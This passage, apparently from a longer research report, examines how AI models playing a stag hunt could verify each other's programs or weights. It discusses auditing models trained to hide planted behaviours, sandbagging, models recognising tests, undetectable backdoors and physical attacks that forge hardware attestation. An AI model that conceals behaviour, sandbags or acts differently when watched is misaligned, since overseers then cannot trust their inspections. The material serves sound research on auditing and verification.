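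Private readings threaten cooperation less when the possible faults in the two programs are unrelated. A hunter who doubts her partner's program then learns nothing about what he has found in hers. As in van Damme and Carlsson's case of independent temptations, both hunters can still choose stag if each fault is unlikely enough. Two programs built from the same base model may predict each other more easily, but a doubt about one extends to the other.

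A report doesn't have to reach everyone with certainty. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) changes Rubinstein's game by adding a mediator who informs both players in the same way. They can then coordinate on the riskier and more rewarding choice if the failure rate of messages is within a limit that depends on the payoffs. In the main stag hunt, if the mediator writes to each hunter separately and messages fail independently, that limit is 1/4, because a hunter who receives the message must be at least 75% sure that her partner did too. Errors in the report make her less sure that he will hunt stag. If a favourable report on a partner is right 90% of the time and there is a separate 90% chance that he has seen it, she can be 81% sure that he will hunt stag. If both figures are 85%, she can be only 72% sure, so she hunts hare.

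Having only two options also helps the hunters. Morris and Shin consider players who choose from a continuous range and want their choices to be close to each other. Even if the best choice is common *p*-belief with *p* very near 1, the only equilibrium is for the players to follow a fixed convention regardless of which choice is best.

### Programs that look alike

A player may know only part of what there is to know about her partner's program. She might be able to test it on inputs she chooses, or know only which company made it. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving her program a list of candidate programs, each with a probability, instead of her partner's code. Their "transparency map" sets which list each program produces, and with no transparency every program produces the same list. With the payoffs in the main table, a hunter should add up the probabilities of the candidates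 that will hunt stag with her and hunt stag if the total is above 3/4.

Duclaux and colleagues adapt the proof searcher to do this. It looks for a proof about each candidate and cooperates if the candidates that pass have a combined probability of at least α, which they call its caution. Unlike the original, it can be left cooperating alone. This could happen if a badly designed map leaves the real partner off the list. It could also happen because each proof assumes that the candidate can identify the proof searcher with certainty, whereas the real partner may be working from a vague list of its own.

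In the worst case, both players can undetectably swap any program for a lookalike that takes a different action. Without randomization, the equilibrium outcomes are then the same as without inspection. If two programs are in equilibrium and one player swaps hers for a lookalike that takes her best response to her partner's action, her partner's program receives the same input and acts as before. Because the programs were in equilibrium, the swap can't raise her payoff, so her original action must already have been a best response.

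If a hare program can look exactly like a stag program, hunting stag together is still an equilibrium, but inspection no longer assures a hunter that her partner will hunt stag. She must still judge how likely he is to have chosen each program, as she did before inspecting. Under Aumann's payoffs, a hare hunter gains by passing for a stag hunter, so she should expect a hare hunter's program to look like a stag program.

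Duclaux and colleagues give the example of black-box testing, in which the partner sees only how a program behaves on a set of test inputs. The program's designer can then change its behaviour on every other input without being noticed. Testing deters this only if the program can't distinguish a test from the real interaction. If it can, even a thousand successful practice hunts are little evidence of how it will behave in a real one. How well anyone can read or test a real model is a separate question.

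Players in a stag hunt need very little transparency to escape this worst case. Suppose they can recognize the program that always hunts stag but can't tell any other programs apart. Either player can submit that program, and a partner who recognizes it will want to hunt stag too. In the prisoner's dilemma, a partner who recognizes an unconditional cooperator has an incentive to exploit it, so players need a recognizable program that cooperates only conditionally.

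Duclaux and colleagues also measured how much transparency cooperation needs, using their eight programs and a prisoner's dilemma. They defined the transparency level as the share of uncertainty about the partner's identity that a player's information removes. They ran behaviour tests, in which programs that behaved alike were hard to tell apart, and code tests, in which programs with similar code were hard to tell apart. For programs with a caution of 0.5, full cooperation first became an equilibrium at a level of 0.14 in the behaviour tests and 0.07 in the code tests. At a caution of 0.8, the required level in the behaviour tests was 0.48. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency. Every simulated population cooperated fully at or above the required level, and none did below it.

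The assurance threshold of 3/4 in the main stag hunt is a similar level of caution, but the simulated cutoffs would mean something different there. Full cooperation is always an equilibrium in the stag hunt, so more transparency could change only how likely players are to reach it, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma full cooperation isn't an equilibrium below the cutoff. The sharp cutoff also depends on an assumption about proof lengths, which is an open question. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to cooperation, but without a single cutoff.

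### Signals of similarity

Players might see even less than a list of candidates. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) give each program only a single number that measures how different the two programs are. A program could then hunt stag with partners similar to itself and hare with the rest.

In the main example, each player chooses a threshold, and her program cooperates if the measured gap between the two players' thresholds is at or below her threshold. The measured gap is the true gap plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. If the thresholds are 1/2 and 3/4, the true gap is 1/4, and the programs cooperate 25% and 50% of the time. If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate. A player who then lowers her threshold defects more often, but she also widens the gap, so her partner defects more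 often too. In the prisoner's dilemma, this makes cooperation an equilibrium if it is valuable enough.

The same calculation for the main stag hunt gives a similar result. Two hunters whose thresholds are both 1 get 4 each. If one of them lowers hers to 0.9, she hunts stag 80% of the time and her partner 90%, and her average payoff falls to 3.48. Two hunters with the same threshold are in equilibrium if it is at least 3/4, or if it is zero or less, in which case both always hunt hare. Thresholds above 1 do no harm in the stag hunt, but they are a mistake in the prisoner's dilemma, because a player could lower hers slightly and defect now and then without affecting her partner.

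Both players hunting hare remains an equilibrium however difference is measured, and two programs that always hunt hare are perfectly similar. Similarity gives each hunter evidence that the other will make the same choice, but they still have to settle on stag or hare.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues find that a reasonable measure of similarity narrows the choice of equilibrium in some symmetric games. If any equilibrium is efficient, it gives both players the same payoff, and every other equilibrium is worse for both. The theorem requires each player's payoff to be the sum of one part that depends on her own action and another that depends on her partner's. The stag hunt doesn't meet this condition, because switching from hare to stag gains a hunter 1 if her partner hunts stag and loses her 3 if her partner hunts hare. The theorem would add little there anyway, since the stag hunt's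 best outcome is already unique and gives both hunters the same payoff. The theorem also doesn't show that players will reach the best equilibrium.

A hunter might justify choosing stag by treating her own choice as evidence of what a similar partner will choose. If she is 80% sure that he will choose whatever she chooses, stag seems to be worth 3.2 and hare 3. Philosophers have long disputed whether this reasoning is sound. The dispute is closely related to Newcomb's problem, in which someone has already predicted your choice and acted on the prediction. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues avoid it by analyzing the people who submit the programs. These people face an ordinary strategic choice, because changing a program changes the measured difference between the two programs, which in turn changes what the partner's program does.

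Learning to use similarity is harder than showing that an equilibrium exists. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a more complex prisoner's dilemma, in which full cooperation gave each player −1 and full defection −5. The networks took turns learning to maximize their payoffs against each other. Starting from random weights, they generally ended up defecting, and none of 26 runs found a cooperative equilibrium. When the researchers first trained each network to do well against both copies of itself and random opponents, 26 of 28 runs reached partial cooperation, and the average payoff across all 28 was about −2.77. The networks cooperated almost fully after this first stage, then cooperated less as they trained against each other. Without the first stage, a network had nothing to gain from cooperating with similar partners, because its partner wasn't doing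 so. A learner in the stag hunt whose partner always hunts hare would face the same difficulty, since every policy that hunts hare with that partner earns 3.

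## The case that a model's weights do not show what it will choose

Two proof searchers can rely on each other because each one's code contains the rule it follows. Training may have made a language model just as likely to cooperate, but its weights contain no such rule. A player could therefore have an exact copy of her partner's model and still have to guess what it will do.

The definitions of program games cover neural networks. Duclaux and colleagues list model weights as one kind of program, and they note that running a program successfully amounts to proving what it does. For a model with 70 billion weights, such a proof takes about 140 billion arithmetic steps for each word or word fragment and covers only one input. An argument from Löb's theorem can't shorten the proof, because it requires a program known to hunt stag whenever it finds a proof, and nobody knows this about a trained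 network.

Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) point out in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that program equilibrium assumes rational designers who pick their programs, and leaves open how an agent should learn or reason for itself. A company that trains a model picks the data and the training method, but it doesn't directly pick the decision rule that training produces. It can therefore sincerely intend to submit a model that hunts stag and end up submitting one that doesn't.

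Copy-matching is still possible with weights, since a computer can easily compare two weight files. But any further training breaks the match, and two identical networks can choose differently if their owners give them different instructions.

### Running a copy

The most direct way to use a partner's weights is to run them and see what the model chooses. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so a copy may hunt stag on one run and hare on the next. The inspector can easily deal with this by running the copy several times. Suppose she starts by treating every frequency of hunting stag as equally likely. If the model hunts stag in all of *n* runs, the chance that it will do so on the next run is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After three such runs she is 80% sure, which is above the main table's threshold of 3/4. Under Aumann's payoffs she needs seven such runs.

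A much bigger problem is that the model's choice depends on all its input, including its owner's instructions, its records of earlier dealings and the results of any tools it uses. An inspector who has only the weights has none of this. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted behaviours in a set of models, training some of the models on documents about how a fictional model behaves. These models showed the behaviour when a prompt told them to act as the fictional model. Someone who ran the same weights without that prompt could easily have missed it.

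The inspector may not need the exact prompt. Suppose she is 60% sure that she has the right one, and thinks the model is 50% likely to hunt stag if she doesn't. If a copy always hunts stag in her trials, she can be 80% sure that the model will too. That is enough for her to hunt stag under the payoffs in the main table, but not under Aumann's, where she needs to be 87.5% sure.

A model may also treat some partners differently. One behaviour in AuditBench was giving only positive feedback to researchers from one company while behaving normally with everyone else. An automated investigator that could only chat with these models rarely noticed this. A hunter's model could likewise hunt stag with everyone except one rival's models, and only an inspector who thought to pose as that rival would find out.

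### Reading activations and weights

An inspector with the weights can also look at a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In one demonstration, the inspected model had to get the user to guess the word "tree" in a game without saying it. The trained model's answers identified both the word and the goal.

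It is hard to know how much to trust such answers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text alone. In a stag hunt, an oracle that reports that a model plans to hunt stag may only be repeating the part of the prompt that mentions a stag.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method in which one copy of a model turns an activation into a written explanation, and a second copy checks the explanation by trying to rebuild the activation from it. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction. The explanations can still be wrong, and sometimes mention details that are not in the text the model was reading. Generating them also takes a lot of computation, because each activation requires hundreds of tokens.

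Other tools describe the weights themselves, or at least the changes that further training made to them. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, made 4,760 small modifications to a model, each of which made it bring up a particular topic, but only after a secret code. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, that makes a modified model name its topic when asked. On 100 modifications not used to train the adapter, the answers averaged 4.76 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.21 without the adapter. However, an adapter trained to name hidden topics was useless for summarizing news that a model had learned. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, use an adapter's weights to predict what it does and how well it performs, without running the model.

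In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of tool on hundreds of modified models with a much wider range of behaviours. One of their tests used a model trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Its answers to 100 questions disclosed 16 of its 52 planted behaviours with the adapter and two without it, but never the objective behind them. The adapter also often produces false reports, especially of behaviours from its own training examples, so it could easily indicate that a model will hunt hare when it won't.

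### Audits of models with something to hide

AuditBench lets researchers compare these tools on the same task. It contains 56 versions of a 70-billion-weight model, each of which was given one of 14 planted behaviours and then trained not to admit it. An AI investigator examined each version 16 times with each tool and made ten guesses about the planted behaviour at the end of each examination. Sheshadri and colleagues counted an examination as a success if any guess was right.

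| What the investigator could do besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 35.5% |
| Push the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Have a helper model write many openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Have a helper model prompt it to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Have a helper model give it plain text to continue | 58.0% |
| Apply an introspection adapter (Shenoy and colleagues) | 59% |

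Most of the best tools just run the model in inventive ways. Tools that read or change activations helped with some versions and hurt with others, and Shenoy and colleagues report a 44% success rate for the best of them. They report 53% for the best earlier tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58%, so the introspection adapter's lead may be very small. How a model was trained mattered about as much as which tool was used. Average success was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues add that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that arise more gradually.

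Human auditors have had mixed results. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 exercise in which three of four teams found a hidden objective planted in a model. Anthropic later reported that interpretability tools had succeeded in its earlier games by helping the auditor trace odd behaviour to the training data. Without that data, an auditor found the hidden motivation 12–15% of the time with written explanations of the model's activations, and less than 3% of the time with other tools. An inspector who has the weights but not the training data should expect to do much worse than those three teams.

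*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game run by the UK AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and gave the three harmless ones distracting habits. After 160 person-hours with access to the models' internals, the other team had classified one of the five correctly. It missed one sandbagger and accused all three harmless models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

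Those false accusations would matter as much in a stag hunt as the missed sandbagger, because they give partners less reason to submit models that hunt stag. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge, though, that five models and one team are too few to estimate an error rate. When Shenoy and colleagues later applied their adapter to the two sandbaggers, 33% of the answers described some kind of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for other misbehaving models, so the answers carry real information about sandbagging, though any single one is weak evidence.

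### Models that recognize a test

All these methods observe a model during an inspection, and the model may behave differently in the hunt. Models are fairly good at distinguishing tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models records of 413 test sessions and 333 real ones. They scored each model by how reliably it rated test sessions as more test-like than real ones, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors.

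A model can also recognize a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that activations distinguish test prompts from real ones in all six models examined. Anthropic's written explanations showed signs of recognition on 26% of the problems in a popular coding test. They showed such signs 16% of the time in a test of destructive actions, although the model never mentioned being tested, and less than 1% of the time in real conversations.

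It is less clear whether recognizing a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. In another, recognizing a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it were separate abilities. Even so, this concern led an outside evaluator to withhold an alignment assessment of a model that appeared to recognize the evaluation.

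Having the weights partly solves this problem. The same paper describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests. By adjusting its activations, they made it behave in a test as it did with real users. An inspector could try this on her copy of a partner's model, though it might not work on a model that wasn't built for the experiment.

She can also tolerate some deception. Suppose she starts at even odds and every stag hunter passes her trials. By the earlier error-rate calculation, she can then rely on a pass as long as fewer than a third of hare hunters would recognize the trials and act like stag hunters.

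The payoffs of a stag hunt also give a model less reason to change its behaviour after a test. Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss a game in which one player can send money to another, the money triples on the way, and the recipient decides how much to return. A recipient that might be a simulation has a reason to be generous, because the real sender may be watching. One that knows it isn't a simulation would rather keep everything. In a stag hunt, a partner whose copy has passed the test can expect the inspector to hunt stag. The partner then gets 4 by hunting stag and 3 by hunting hare, so it should hunt stag as its copy did, even if it can tell the hunt from the test. The same is true under Aumann's payoffs of 9 and 8. This argument applies only to a partner that responds to its payoffs, and a trained model may behave differently in tests out of habit, whatever it stands to gain.

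### Planted behaviour that nobody can feasibly detect

For some networks, even better tools than those used in the audits could not find everything. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) shows that someone who trains a network can make it behave normally on almost every input and differently on a few that only the trainer knows how to produce. Under standard assumptions in cryptography, no practical amount of testing reveals the change to someone who can only run the network. The paper also gives examples that stay hidden from someone who can read every weight, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

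*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the result to a class of deeper networks. The altered and honest networks are so alike statistically that even unlimited computing power would barely help to tell them apart. The trainer can find pairs of very different inputs that the network treats as almost the same, but nobody else can do so in a reasonable time. The proof requires a fixed, random first layer, which ordinary language models don't have, and limits on how much later layers can stretch or shrink differences. Bogdanov and colleagues note that other work covers some language models, but only with cryptographic methods that are far from practical.

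Attackers are also limited in what they can hide. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers hidden behaviours that entered a model only through the labels on its training examples. An inspector with the weights, the model's full input and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the condition that triggers such a behaviour, in the simplest case by repeating the attacker's training. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with the theory. The result doesn't cover behaviour that an attacker writes directly into the weights, or models that consult an outside service. The inspector also needs the labelled examples, and one who has never seen the model misbehave may not have any.

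Networks with undetectable planted behaviour are real examples of the lookalike programs described earlier.

### Partners who want to be read

Much of this evidence comes from models trained to resist inspection. In the main table, neither a stag hunter nor a hare hunter has a reason to put effort into hiding its choice. This is a strong reply to the evidence, because a partner who wants to be understood can make inspection much easier than it was in the audits.

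The inspector also has a narrower question than the auditors, who had to work out what was wrong with a model that might have any of countless faults. Sheshadri and colleagues found that checking a hypothesis is easy compared with thinking of the right one, and the inspector already has hers, which is that the model will hunt stag in this hunt. She only needs enough confidence in it to pass her threshold, and can leave the rest of the model unexplained. If she is already 60% sure that her partner will hunt stag, a favourable reading takes her past the threshold as long as stag hunters get one more than twice as often as hare hunters.

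A willing partner can give the inspector his model's prompt, stored memories and list of tools, and fix the random draws so that her copy makes the same choice his model will make. He can also start from a public model she already knows and change it only with a small adapter. An introspection adapter takes a lot of resources to develop, but few to apply to many modified versions of the same model.

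He could also have a short ordinary program decide whether to hunt stag and leave only the other work to the model. The theorems about readable programs then apply to that decision. This works well if hunting stag is a single decision. But in a joint project that takes months, the model makes thousands of smaller choices after the program has committed to the stag, and any of them could make the project fail.

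Willing partners can remove a fault without finding it. In the sandbagging game, training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every sandbagger. This training was less useful for detecting sandbaggers because it sometimes improved harmless models too. But two hunters who only want the stag don't need to know which models had the fault, so they could agree to train both models on demonstrations of hunting stag. Demonstrations of other tasks didn't work, however, and Taylor and colleagues caution that their sandbaggers may have been unusually easy to correct.

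The reply assumes that the partner is in a stag hunt. If he would gain more by letting the inspector hunt alone, he has good reason to hide that, and she can't read his payoffs from the weights either. Even a partner who means to cooperate may have a fault that he hasn't noticed.

Under Aumann's payoffs, a hare hunter gains 1 if the inspector trusts him. If the inspector hunts stag only with partners who pass her inspection, a stag hunter averages 9*t* and a disguised hare hunter averages 7 + *f*, where *t* and *f* are again their chances of passing. If the inspection can't tell them apart, hunting stag is better for the partner only when more than 7/8 of stag hunters pass. If it catches every disguise, the threshold falls to 7/9. If it passes half of disguised hare hunters, they average 7.5. A stag hunter then averages 8.1 if 90% of stag hunters pass but only 7.2 if 80% do, so unreliable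 inspection can give partners a reason to deceive.

Readable designs can break this circle if a hare hunter can't imitate them. The inspector could then hunt hare with any partner whose program she can't read. A hare hunter would get 7 whether or not she could read his program, and a stag hunter with a readable program would get 9, minus whatever he gave up to make it readable. Making it readable is worthwhile if he gives up less than 2, or less than 1 in the main table. But a hare hunter could still show her a readable stag program and run a different one, so under Aumann's payoffs she also needs evidence that the program she read is the one that will run.

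## Verifying a model's identity and training history, and what it costs

An inspector can check which program or model is running without interpreting any weights. If others have already watched the same model play many stag hunts, she can then rely on their records.

Suppose a public record shows that a model hunted stag in 95 of 100 hunts under certain instructions. An inspector with no other information should expect it to hunt stag about 94% of the time. She must also judge whether her partner is running that model with those instructions. If she thinks any other model is equally likely to hunt stag or hare, she must be at least 57% sure of her partner's identity to hunt stag in the main game, and at least 85% sure under Aumann's payoffs.

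### Hashing the weights

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash, 32 bytes long for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single weight gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. An auditor who has tested a model can publish the hash of its weights, and anyone with a copy of the partner's weights can check whether their hash matches. A partner who wants to keep his weights secret can publish their hash in advance, which commits him to those weights without revealing them.

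Hashing a model's weights is quick. A model with 13 billion weights takes up 26 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a processor that hashes one gigabyte a second finishes in 26 seconds.

A hash identifies a file, but the partner may store that file and run something else. A hash also doesn't show how similar two files are, so a model's record of 100 hunts no longer applies automatically after even one harmless training step.

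### Attestation by secure hardware

Attestation connects a hash to a running machine. Some processors have a protected area, known as a secure enclave or trusted execution environment, that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. A typical check goes like this:

1. The inspector sends a fresh random number, so that her partner can't reuse an old report.
2. The processor hashes the software in the protected area. That software hashes the weights and anything else it loads.
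3. The processor signs the hashes and the random number with a secret key that the manufacturer has certified.
4. The inspector verifies the signature and compares the hashes with the ones she expects.

Trusted hardware can report which model a machine loaded, but an inspector still needs other evidence of how that model behaves. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe trusted hardware as faster than cryptographic proofs, but note that users must trust the chip's maker and the enclave's design. Large models can already run on it. According to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk, Nvidia began shipping a graphics processor with these protections in 2023, and Google announced cloud machines that use the processor in 2025.

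Three attacks published in 2025 showed that someone with physical access to a machine can defeat this protection. Battering RAM and WireTap work on servers with DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail was the first to work on the newer DDR5 (The Hacker News, 2025). In WireTap and TEE.fail, the attacker puts a small device between a memory chip and its slot and records the encrypted data that passes through. Because the processor always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way, the attacker can build a codebook by writing known values and recording their encrypted forms. Keysight (2025) explains that WireTap recovered a signing key this way, which let the attacker forge a report for any software.

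TEE.fail extracted such keys from fully updated Intel and AMD machines. The researchers then ran unprotected AI workloads while passing Nvidia's attestation. According to *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025), the device costs about $1,000, and the attack takes three minutes once the attacker has also compromised the operating system's kernel. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix.

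A cloud customer who trusts the data centre can take reassurance from the fact that an attack requires physical access. This is much less reassuring in a stag hunt, where the machine may belong to the partner being inspected, who can open the case and already controls the kernel. Under the payoffs in the main table, he gains nothing by forging a report, but under Aumann's payoffs a forged report is worth 1 to him each time he uses it. Two players worried about this can run their programs in a data centre that neither owns. They would still be exposed to flaws that an attacker can exploit remotely, several of which also appear in Unmitigated Risk's timeline.

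### Proofs that a model gave an answer

A zero-knowledge proof of inference removes the need to trust hardware. It convinces anyone who checks it that a committed model gave a certain output for a certain input, without revealing the weights. Most of the systems that Xia and colleagues measured work roughly as follows:

1. The partner commits to his weights by publishing a short fingerprint of them.
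2. He rounds the model's numbers to whole numbers and rewrites each step of the calculation as an equation between integers modulo a large prime.
3. He proves the matrix multiplications with a method called sumcheck. Each entry in a matrix product is a long sum. In each round the verifier sends a random challenge, the partner answers with a short polynomial, and the number of remaining terms halves, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. A false total has almost no chance of surviving every challenge.
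4. Some functions are awkward to write as equations. For these he proves that each pair of input and output appears in a table fixed in advance.
5. The verifier checks everything against the fingerprint, usually within a few seconds.

Producing the proof takes the most computation, because it has to account for every intermediate value in a kind of arithmetic that AI chips aren't designed for. Xia and colleagues measured slowdowns of 249 and 341 times for one layer of a 7-billion-weight model. An earlier system, zkLLM, took 986 seconds to commit to a 13-billion-weight model and 803 seconds to prove one pass through it. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that a reply of 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) would take 41 days if both the commitment and the proof had to be done for every token.

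Proving has since become much faster, partly because newer systems prove a whole reply at once instead of starting again for every token. Xia and colleagues list a prover from the company Attestable that handles 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-weight model on one graphics processor. At that rate, 2,000 tokens take about 38 seconds.

A stag hunt requires little of such a system, because the decision can be a single word. If the rules treat the model's output as the player's move, the partner can prove to the inspector, before she chooses, that his model answered "stag". She then responds to a move that is already fixed, as in one-way reading. If he can still do something else, the proof shows only what his model answered, and she has to trust him to follow it.

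The fingerprint also has to belong to a model she knows something about. Xia and colleagues describe an attack in which a provider chooses weights that make a large model do only the work of a much smaller one, and the proof is still valid. *NanoZK* (2026) includes a step that compares the fingerprint with the announced model's identity, which prevents this attack if she knows something about the announced model. The proving software can also be faulty. When Xia and colleagues tested a revised version of zkLLM's public code, it still accepted a proof after someone had changed the weights.

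### Checking outputs without a full proof

An inspector who has the stated model can check her partner's outputs with far less computation by rerunning it. *DiFR* uses the random numbers that determine each token. If both players know the seed for those numbers, the stated model should produce nearly the same text on her machine as on his, and more mismatches than usual suggest a different model. The method requires no extra computation from the partner, and it can detect within 300 tokens that a model's weights have been rounded to four bits.

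Even the right model can give different text when it runs the same prompt twice. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly, and busy servers change the order. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server that generates text quickly, rechecks it with the additions in a fixed order, and redoes any part that differs before releasing it. If an inspector could reproduce the text exactly, they could treat a single mismatch as a warning.

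Other checks compare activations instead of words. The partner supplies a fingerprint of his model's activations, and the inspector runs the same text through her copy to check it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that a cheat can write any text he likes, run the stated model over it afterwards, and hand over matching fingerprints. In a stag hunt he could type "stag" himself, and the fingerprints would show only that the model had processed the word.

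Spot checks fall between replay and full proof. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the values computed in a run and reveals only those along a path through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds for a 7-billion-weight model, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove the same model's run. The client verifies the revealed values in 12 milliseconds, holding only a commitment to the weights. Spot checks give weaker assurance than a full proof, since a small change elsewhere in the network may go undetected.

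*VeriLLM* (2025) combines recomputation with audits of randomly chosen values, and the machines doing the work can't distinguish checks from real requests. That feature would be very useful against models that behave differently when they recognize a test.

All of these checks are better at catching a cheaper substitute than a slightly altered model. A partner could train the stated model to hunt hare and change almost nothing else it does. Three hundred tokens of its ordinary text would probably look normal, and its choice of stag or hare is too short for a statistical test. Checking the model's full reasoning in the hunt helps, because a long argument for hunting stag gives the inspector much more text to compare.

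### Testing whether one model derives from another

A partner who has adapted a public model can't match its hash, but he can show that his model descends from it. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) calculates how unlikely the similarities between two models' weights would be if the models had been trained separately. The similarities remained statistically significant even for a model trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train the original. The same method confirmed that a leaked model from the company Mistral derived from Meta's Llama 2.

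*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to test whether one model was derived from another without access to the weights. The tester sends many varied prompts to the suspected child, its supposed parent and a group of unrelated models. Unrelated models give some of the same answers by chance, so the tester concludes that the two models are related only if the suspected child's answers match the parent's much more often than the unrelated models' answers do.

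A third approach uses the order in which a model saw its training data, since models tend to remember text better if they saw it later in training. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test that can give exact probabilities, but the tester needs the developer's training data. The tester must also either collect a lot of text from the suspected model or retrain several other models.

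These tests were mostly designed to catch people who hide where a model came from, and a willing stag hunter would be glad to pass. But passing is weak evidence of what he will do, because a model can pass even after heavy retraining, and turning a stag hunter into a hare hunter takes only a little. Still, if 90% of a base model's known descendants hunt stag, an inspector who confirms that a model is one of its descendants has a good starting estimate of how it will play. That is enough to justify hunting stag in the main game if she has no reason to think this descendant is unusual.

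### Proving how a model was trained

To learn what happened after the base model, a verifier needs evidence about the training itself. The oldest method still discussed is proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021. The trainer saves the model at regular intervals and records which data the model trained on in between. The verifier picks a few intervals, repeats the training, and checks whether the result is close to the next saved version. Repeating 1% of the run takes about 1% of the original computation. Because of rounding, she has to accept small differences, which a careful cheat can exploit to some extent, and she can't be certain about the intervals she skipped.

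Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed proof-of-training-data in 2023. The trainer gives the verifier the training data, the code and saved versions of the model. The verifier's checks include testing whether each version has memorized the data it was supposedly just trained on. This makes it harder to leave data out of the record or add data that was never used. The method requires the trainer to be willing to show the verifier the data.

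Zero-knowledge proofs of training avoid that disclosure. *ZKBoost* (2026) defines such a proof as showing that the prover knows a dataset from which a stated training algorithm produces the committed model. Proving every step is very slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites the Kaizen system, which took about 15 minutes for each training step of a small image classifier. A slowdown of 1,000 times would turn three months of training into 250 years on the same hardware, so fully proving a large model's initial training is not yet feasible.

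Fine-tuning is much more manageable, because the base model stays fixed and only a small adapter changes. Xia and colleagues report that proving each step takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times longer than the step itself. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a system that takes 17 to 31 seconds per step and combines the steps into a single certificate. At that rate, proving a run of 1,000 steps would take between five and nine hours. In a third system, also described by Xia and colleagues, the trainer commits to intermediate values during fine-tuning, and secure hardware later repeats a random sample of the work. This slows training by only 11–36%, but it requires trusting the hardware again and, for a 14-billion-weight model, storing at least 179 gigabytes per 2,048 training examples.

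An inspector can have perfect proof that a model was fine-tuned on a particular set of documents and still not know whether it hunts stag. Access to the data helps a good deal, since auditors have often traced odd behaviour back to it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, with which she could get a proven answer to a question about hidden data, such as whether any document mentions the hunt.

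Liang and colleagues take a different route that suits a stag hunt better. They leave out the training history and prove how the finished model performs:

1. The auditor decides how to score the model.
2. The trainer commits to the weights.
3. Only then does the auditor choose the test questions, so the trainer can't adjust the model to suit them.
4. The trainer proves the committed model's score.

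Generating the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times include only the operations the prototype covers. The auditor verifies the proof in less than half a second.

An inspector could use descriptions of stag hunts as the questions and score the answer "stag". The usual score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that answer. If the average score is no higher than 0.287, the model gives "stag" an average probability of at least 3/4, which is her threshold in the main game. Under Aumann's payoffs the limit is 0.133. She learns this without seeing the weights or the data. The proof applies only to the questions she asked, and she must still check that the committed weights are the ones that make the decision.

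### Letting a short program make the choice

All of this is a lot of work to predict one choice, and the partner can avoid most of it by leaving that choice to a short program, which might have 20 lines. The program requests an attestation report from the other player's machine, checks the signature, and hunts stag if the other machine is running the same program. Otherwise it hunts hare.

This is a copy-matcher, but its narrowness does little harm here because the players can agree on the exact text beforehand. Having each program compare the other's hash with its own also avoids a circular dependency. If each program instead contained the other's hash, neither player could finish first, because adding a hash to a program changes its own hash.

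Anyone who can program can read 20 lines, but those lines call on much longer software to check signatures and decode messages. An attacker who finds a bug in that software could send a malformed report that crashes the program or makes it hunt stag alone. Formal verification can rule out such bugs with a computer-checked mathematical proof about the code. In the past, hardly anyone could afford it. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives the standard example of seL4, the core of an operating system, whose 8,700 lines of code required 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years of work.

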